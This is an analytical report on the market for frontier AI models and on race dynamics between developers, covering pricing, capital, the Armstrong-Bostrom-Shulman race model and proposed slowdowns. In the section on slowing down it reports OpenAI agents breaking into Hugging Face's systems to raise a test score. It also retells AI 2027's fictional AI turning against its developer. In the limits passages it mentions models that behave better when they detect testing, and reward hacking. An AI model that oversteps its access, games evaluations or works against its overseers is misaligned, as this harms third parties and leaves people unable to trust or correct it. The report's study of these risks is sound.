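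Lower prices also bring in more use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng studied the market with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. They found rapid entry by new developers and hosting companies. Open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, but customers still used closed models more. They also estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand was just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) takes its elasticity results from the same study. The effect on total spending is:

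spending after ÷ spending before = (price after ÷ price before)^(1 − elasticity)

A 90% price cut raises spending by 26% if the price elasticity of demand is 1.1, and leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is 1. Lower prices alone would not explain the large growth in revenue since 2024, so better models and new uses must also have raised demand.

Data from Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, show that open models handled 13% of its text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Even so, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Since Anthropic's models are closed, they must have handled less than half the text, so customers paid Anthropic on average at least about twice as much as they paid everyone else for the same amount of text. Customers evidently moved much of their work to cheaper models within months, but still paid more for the best ones where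 they thought it worthwhile.

Leading on such a platform is profitable, but the leader keeps the demanding work only while its model is noticeably better at it. As cheap models improve, a smaller share of work needs anything better. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI cut the price of one of its top models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

### Why consumers are different

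ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. More than 70% of users' messages were unrelated to work. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number of weekly users at 800 million. ChatGPT kept gaining users while Anthropic, Google and others offered models that were about as good or sometimes better.

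Consumers can open another chatbot for free, so what discourages them from switching is mostly habit and the loss of their saved conversations. They also often gain little by switching. People only slightly preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini, so many would barely notice a modest lead in capability. A business that runs millions of programming tasks can measure the same difference and has a financial reason to act on it.

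Distribution seems to matter more than having the best model for winning consumers. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users. It reached that number mainly by building the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and its other apps. Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, helped by a popular image editor and by Google's control of Android. ChatGPT also grew over that period, so many people were probably adding a second chatbot rather than leaving the first.

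OpenAI acted as though its users might switch to a better model. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Consumers might leave if a rival were much better for a long time, but no rival has yet had such a lead.

### Capital follows the lead

Investors can help a leader stay ahead by funding its chip purchases on better terms than its rivals get. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. To raise $50 billion, it would have had to sell about 21% of the company at the first valuation and about 5% at the second.

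The stock-market listing raised much more. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public, though part of the offering was for existing shareholders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other partners bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

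Anthropic's rivals also have access to capital. SpaceX, which owns xAI's Grok models, had raised $75 billion in its listing five months earlier, and Google can pay for chips from the profits of its other businesses. Anthropic's new shareholders have not agreed to stop funding other developers, and some of them supply Anthropic or compete with it.

Investors also don't seem to regard the lead as secure. The valuations they discussed for Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in the autumn, after they learned that growth had slowed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its riskier debt yielded around 8.5%. The shares rose on their first day of trading, but shareholders can accept more risk than lenders because they share in the gains from very good outcomes.

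Capital can most clearly create a lasting advantage by buying scarce assets first, the second of Lieberman and Montgomery's mechanisms. By November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Other developers can't get the chips Anthropic has reserved, at least until manufacturers can make more.

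The same commitments would be a burden if it lost customers. According to The Standard, about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The average for the remaining years to 2030 is therefore:

($447.5 billion − $69.8 billion) ÷ 3.25 years = $116 billion a year

If a better rival took 30% of Anthropic's revenue at October's run rate, Anthropic would earn about $57 billion a year. That is $13 billion less than the first year's commitments, even before it pays its staff. Its cash could cover that gap for a while, but Anthropic could not spend $116 billion a year for long on that revenue. Capital can therefore help a developer survive being a few months behind, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer can afford to stay behind.

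### What a late rival could still win

A developer that is four months late can probably still win over software companies that already use several models, if its model is better or much cheaper. It would have more trouble with a large business that has signed a multi-year contract with a rival or given thousands of employees the rival's tools, though few such contracts are old enough to have been tested. Consumers would probably be the hardest to win over, unless the developer could reach them as easily as Google or Meta can. A better model alone has not yet drawn most users away from ChatGPT.

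More capable AI could raise or lower the cost of changing supplier. An agent that could rewrite and retest a company's software in a day would make switching much cheaper. But an agent that had spent a year learning how a company works might be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, unless the company could transfer what it had learned to another developer's model.

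## What do close rivals do to the choice between racing and slowing down?

A developer with a close rival can't slow down for long without losing first place. A six-month lead leaves time for testing, security and safety research, but a three-week lead leaves almost none. Simple models of technology races suggest that close competition makes developers take more risks, especially when each knows how close the others are. Still, in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work without waiting for the other to do the same. The delays were short, and outsiders could check little of what the companies said about them.

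### A lead as time to spend

Suppose that a leader is two months ahead of a follower and both advance at the same pace. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after two months. If the leader works at half speed instead, it has four months:

time until the follower draws level = lead ÷ (1 − leader's pace ÷ follower's pace)

Slowing down gradually gives the leader no more extra time for safety than stopping would. At half speed, the leader takes four months to do two months' worth of its usual work, so it gains two months, the same as if it had stopped for two months.

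The main practical argument for coordination between close rivals is that two leaders can delay longer together than either can alone. Suppose the first company is two months ahead of the second, and the second is five months ahead of everyone else. If both leaders stopped, a third company would need five months to catch up with the second. If only the first stopped, it would lose its lead after two months.

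The amount of safety work that developers can do in a month is harder to estimate. Anthropic took about four months to build the safeguards it wanted before it offered Mythos-class models to the public. AI could speed up safety research, but The Free Press Journal reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts this help will keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

### Racing to the precipice

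Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the pressure to cut corners into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so the team with the highest score wins:

score = ability − safety

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

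Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, with the leader 0.3 ahead and an enmity of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by choosing just under 0.2. The rival would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than losing, so the leader has to choose a lower level. If the leader chooses 0.3, the rival could win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain and gain it nothing. The leader therefore settles on 0.3, and the race has a 70% chance of ending in disaster.

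This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The general rule is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.05 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 95%. With half the enmity, a lead of 0.3 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.6.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's ability at random between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

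| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in this model partly because it narrows the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. More knowledge also raises the risk, because a leader that knows its rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. For two teams that know everything, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. These percentages follow from invented values, so only the direction of the changes is informative.

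### Where the results reverse

Neither result always holds, even in the original model. When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer. With a maximum ability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

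Knowing a rival's ability can also lower the risk. When maximum ability and enmity are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own abilities have a 78% chance of disaster, which falls to 67% if they also know each other's. In a later model of technology races between states, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager likewise found that the effect of information depends on the race, so openness can raise or lower the risk.

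Another strong assumption is that the highest score always wins. Real projects suffer delays and have lucky breaks. Suppose that two teams know they are equally able, their enmity is 1, and luck adds a difference to their scores that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by about the size of the cut. Winning is worth the team's safety level, and the cut costs it something only in the half of cases where it wins:

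cut × safety level = cut × ½

The two sides balance at a safety level of 0.5. Without luck, the same teams would take no precautions. When luck matters, close rivals still take large risks, but knowing that they are level doesn't lead them to drop all precautions.

The model's teams also choose only once and then either succeed or cause a disaster, while real companies can have a smaller accident, learn from it and change course. The teams cannot make binding agreements either, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move the teams away from a dangerous equilibrium.

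### Two months in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, an American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its best AI is working against it while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain uses its lead to slow down or keeps racing.

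AI 2027 is a scenario with two endings. In the first, the fictional developer OpenBrain keeps using its AI system after superficial fixes because it fears losing its lead. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself and eventually kills humanity. In the second, OpenBrain slows down, goes back to an older model that people can monitor more easily, and brings in outside researchers. They build successors whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives.

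A story can't show that two months would be enough. Even in the second ending, OpenBrain doesn't rely on those two months alone, because the American government gives it the computing power of its domestic competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommend something similar, since they think merging is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Combining resources this way also leaves very few people in control of the most powerful AI.

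The scenario's timing is less remote than it was in 2025. Mowshowitz judges that the doubling of pace METR measured at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario projected.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment for when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI that includes this change.

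The new policy resembles the rule in the race model, where a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. A company can defend the policy by saying that a pause with no lead would only let a less careful rival go first. But if all the leading companies had this policy and were level, none would pause. Each company also has to judge its own lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because some rival would always refuse.

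On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the 1,224 signatories wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole frontier, but did not yet call for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

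Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to slow down is then worthless without a penalty for breaking it. The signatories' statement fits a milder game, in which a company prefers to slow down if its rivals do too. Those companies would mainly need proof that the others had slowed. It is unclear which game describes the industry, and companies may be playing different ones.

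### Slowing down without an agreement

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training. He also said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September after another incident.

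Anthropic's steps were more deliberate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if safety work went badly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considered six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

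The six-week delay probably doesn't hold back all of Anthropic's work equally, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning while the next base model is delayed. If it did, it would use up most of the seven-week lead that Anthropic's best released model had over OpenAI's in November. Tech Trenches points out that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before the stock-market listing, so the most visible products were not late.

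Amodei compares Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait costs only the difference between researching with the new model and researching with the old one:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − pace with old model ÷ pace with new model)

| Pace with the new model, compared with the old | Time lost to a 14-day wait | Time lost to a 90-day wait |
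|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |

The rule holds Anthropic back only slightly while each new model helps a little more than the last, but would hold it back much more if AI took over most of the research. That is useful in a rule meant to slow development, but it also means that Anthropic will be most tempted to drop the rule when it matters most. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

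Not everyone slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

Under the race model, we would not expect even these modest steps from rivals so close together. One explanation is that an accident like the Hugging Face breach harms the company that causes it, even if the rest of the world recovers. Another is that the delays hurt companies less than they seem to. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflected investors' view of the delay.

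### What outsiders can check

The companies could take most of these steps alone, but that also leaves them in charge of deciding whether they have kept their word.

| Step | Who has to act | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | The prospectus mentions a delay of over a month, but the start dates are private |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Very little without access to its systems |
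| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI's statements and, later, its release dates |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | The evaluators' reports, after redactions |
| Pachocki's common limits | All leading developers | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | Congress and a regulator | Whatever the law required companies to disclose |

The 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. An experiment on how models learn could count as either safety or capability research, and Anthropic decides which. Embedded evaluators could review such decisions, but Mowshowitz says companies are not giving them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

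Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and let regulators block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Diario TI notes that he gave no values for those thresholds. Waiting 90 days alone would be very risky for a company with a three-month lead, but if every American developer had to wait, none would lose much ground to the others.

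### Common limits, and what they would measure

Pachocki proposes a shared ceiling, under which developers would commit not to go beyond a certain pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, until they had reached a specific safety milestone. The milestone could be, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes an earlier statement in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards exist.

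He set no first limit and no date, PYMNTS reports. There may not be long to choose one. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached 0.732. At 2026's pace of 0.156 a year:

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 = 0.21 years, or about 2.5 months

(0.732 − 0.68) ÷ 0.156 = 0.33 years, or 4 months

OpenAI could therefore enter that range around February 2027. As of late November, neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's coverage mentioned any other developer agreeing to the limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

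Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a badly designed task can teach a model to seek a higher score in unwanted ways.

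Anthropic's tests offer some support for Kaplan's last point. IT之家 reports that automated ratings of misaligned behaviour fell as the company's models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models behave better, a limit on pretraining could make models less safe at a given level of ability. But more capable models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them, so the lower ratings may partly reflect better behaviour during tests than in ordinary use.

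Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. This would be harder to game than one number but also harder to negotiate, since companies would have to agree on every test and on what to do when the tests disagree. Nathan Lambert goes further, arguing in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

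### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

American companies could slow down together and still lose their lead to developers who don't join them. Chinese companies are about four to seven months behind in general ability, so an American pause longer than that would let them catch up if they kept their pace. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

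Amodei replies that a lead of several months leaves room for a shorter delay. Suppose that American developers are 150 days ahead and a 90-day waiting period applies to each new generation. If each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the old one does, each wait shortens the lead by 18 days, and the lead lasts for eight generations. If each new model doubles the pace, the lead lasts for only three. Amodei would protect the lead with controls on chip exports and limits on China's access to foreign data centres, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

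Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei does, because he doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier far beyond the American models they follow. Their reliance on distillation gives his view some support, since they can't copy a model that hasn't been released. But Moonshot and Zhipu do much of their own research, and nobody has seen how fast they would progress with less to copy.

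A delay can also protect a lead if the developer uses the time to prevent theft of its model's weights, and Anthropic is spending part of its six weeks on this. By lead time alone, the bargain is demanding. Against a rival five months behind, a six-week delay pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by about 28 percentage points:

6 weeks ÷ 21.7 weeks = 28%

Preventing theft has other benefits, since the thief could use the model for attacks as well as research.

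Open-weight models are a harder problem, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If American companies stopped at a certain level of ability, open-weight developers would probably reach it within four to seven months, or somewhat longer as measured by private tests. If those developers didn't accept the same limit, the American companies would have to meet their safety milestone in that time or drop the limit to stay ahead. Those months could still be useful if defenders spent them fixing security flaws that the leading models had found, as Project Glasswing's partners did with Mythos.

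Other critics think pacing doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei answers that developers can build powerful AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason for that confidence, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included China and everyone else. If Amodei would not, competition isn't his main reason for rejecting a pause.

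### Would an agreement be a cartel?

Companies that agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. US competition law forbids many agreements to limit output, and a safety motive may not excuse them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each company could adopt individually, although a limit that all of them chose after talking privately might still look like an agreement. A law would be safer because the government would impose the restriction, and it would also bind companies that refused to join voluntarily. Its prospects are uncertain, since ChinaTalk reports that President Trump dismissed the September push for a slowdown as a conspiracy.

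According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, said that Amodei's plan for regulation would let established developers write the rules and shut others out, and that nobody had explained how to keep the regulator honest. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) gives a similar objection to the July statement, along with the complaint that the signatories' companies could stop on their own.

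Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of Le Pogam's objection. A limit on the most capable models would also let challengers catch up while the leaders waited, which a conventional cartel tries to prevent. But a challenger that reached the frontier would face the same testing and legal costs as the established companies with less money to pay for them, and those companies would have helped design the tests. An independent regulator could reduce the established companies' advantage if it had enough expertise not to depend on them for advice.

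### Does publishing progress data speed up the race?

In the race model, a company takes less care when it learns that its rival is close. Pachocki knew that OpenAI's loss curve would help competitors judge its position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

In the racing model, the danger comes from knowing who is ahead and by how much. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report don't remove that danger, because they protect information about its methods rather than its position.

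That knowledge doesn't always make things worse. When two teams in the earlier table know everyone's ability, a quarter of the races have a gap of 1 or more, and the leader then takes full precautions. A company that wrongly believes its rival has a much better hidden model might also feel less pressure to race once it sees the real figures. The danger is greatest when two companies learn from the data that they are almost level, which is roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be.

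Secrecy also has a drawback, because companies can't verify that a rival has slowed down if they know nothing about its progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping abilities secret can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. So far, disclosure has led to more disclosure: Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own.
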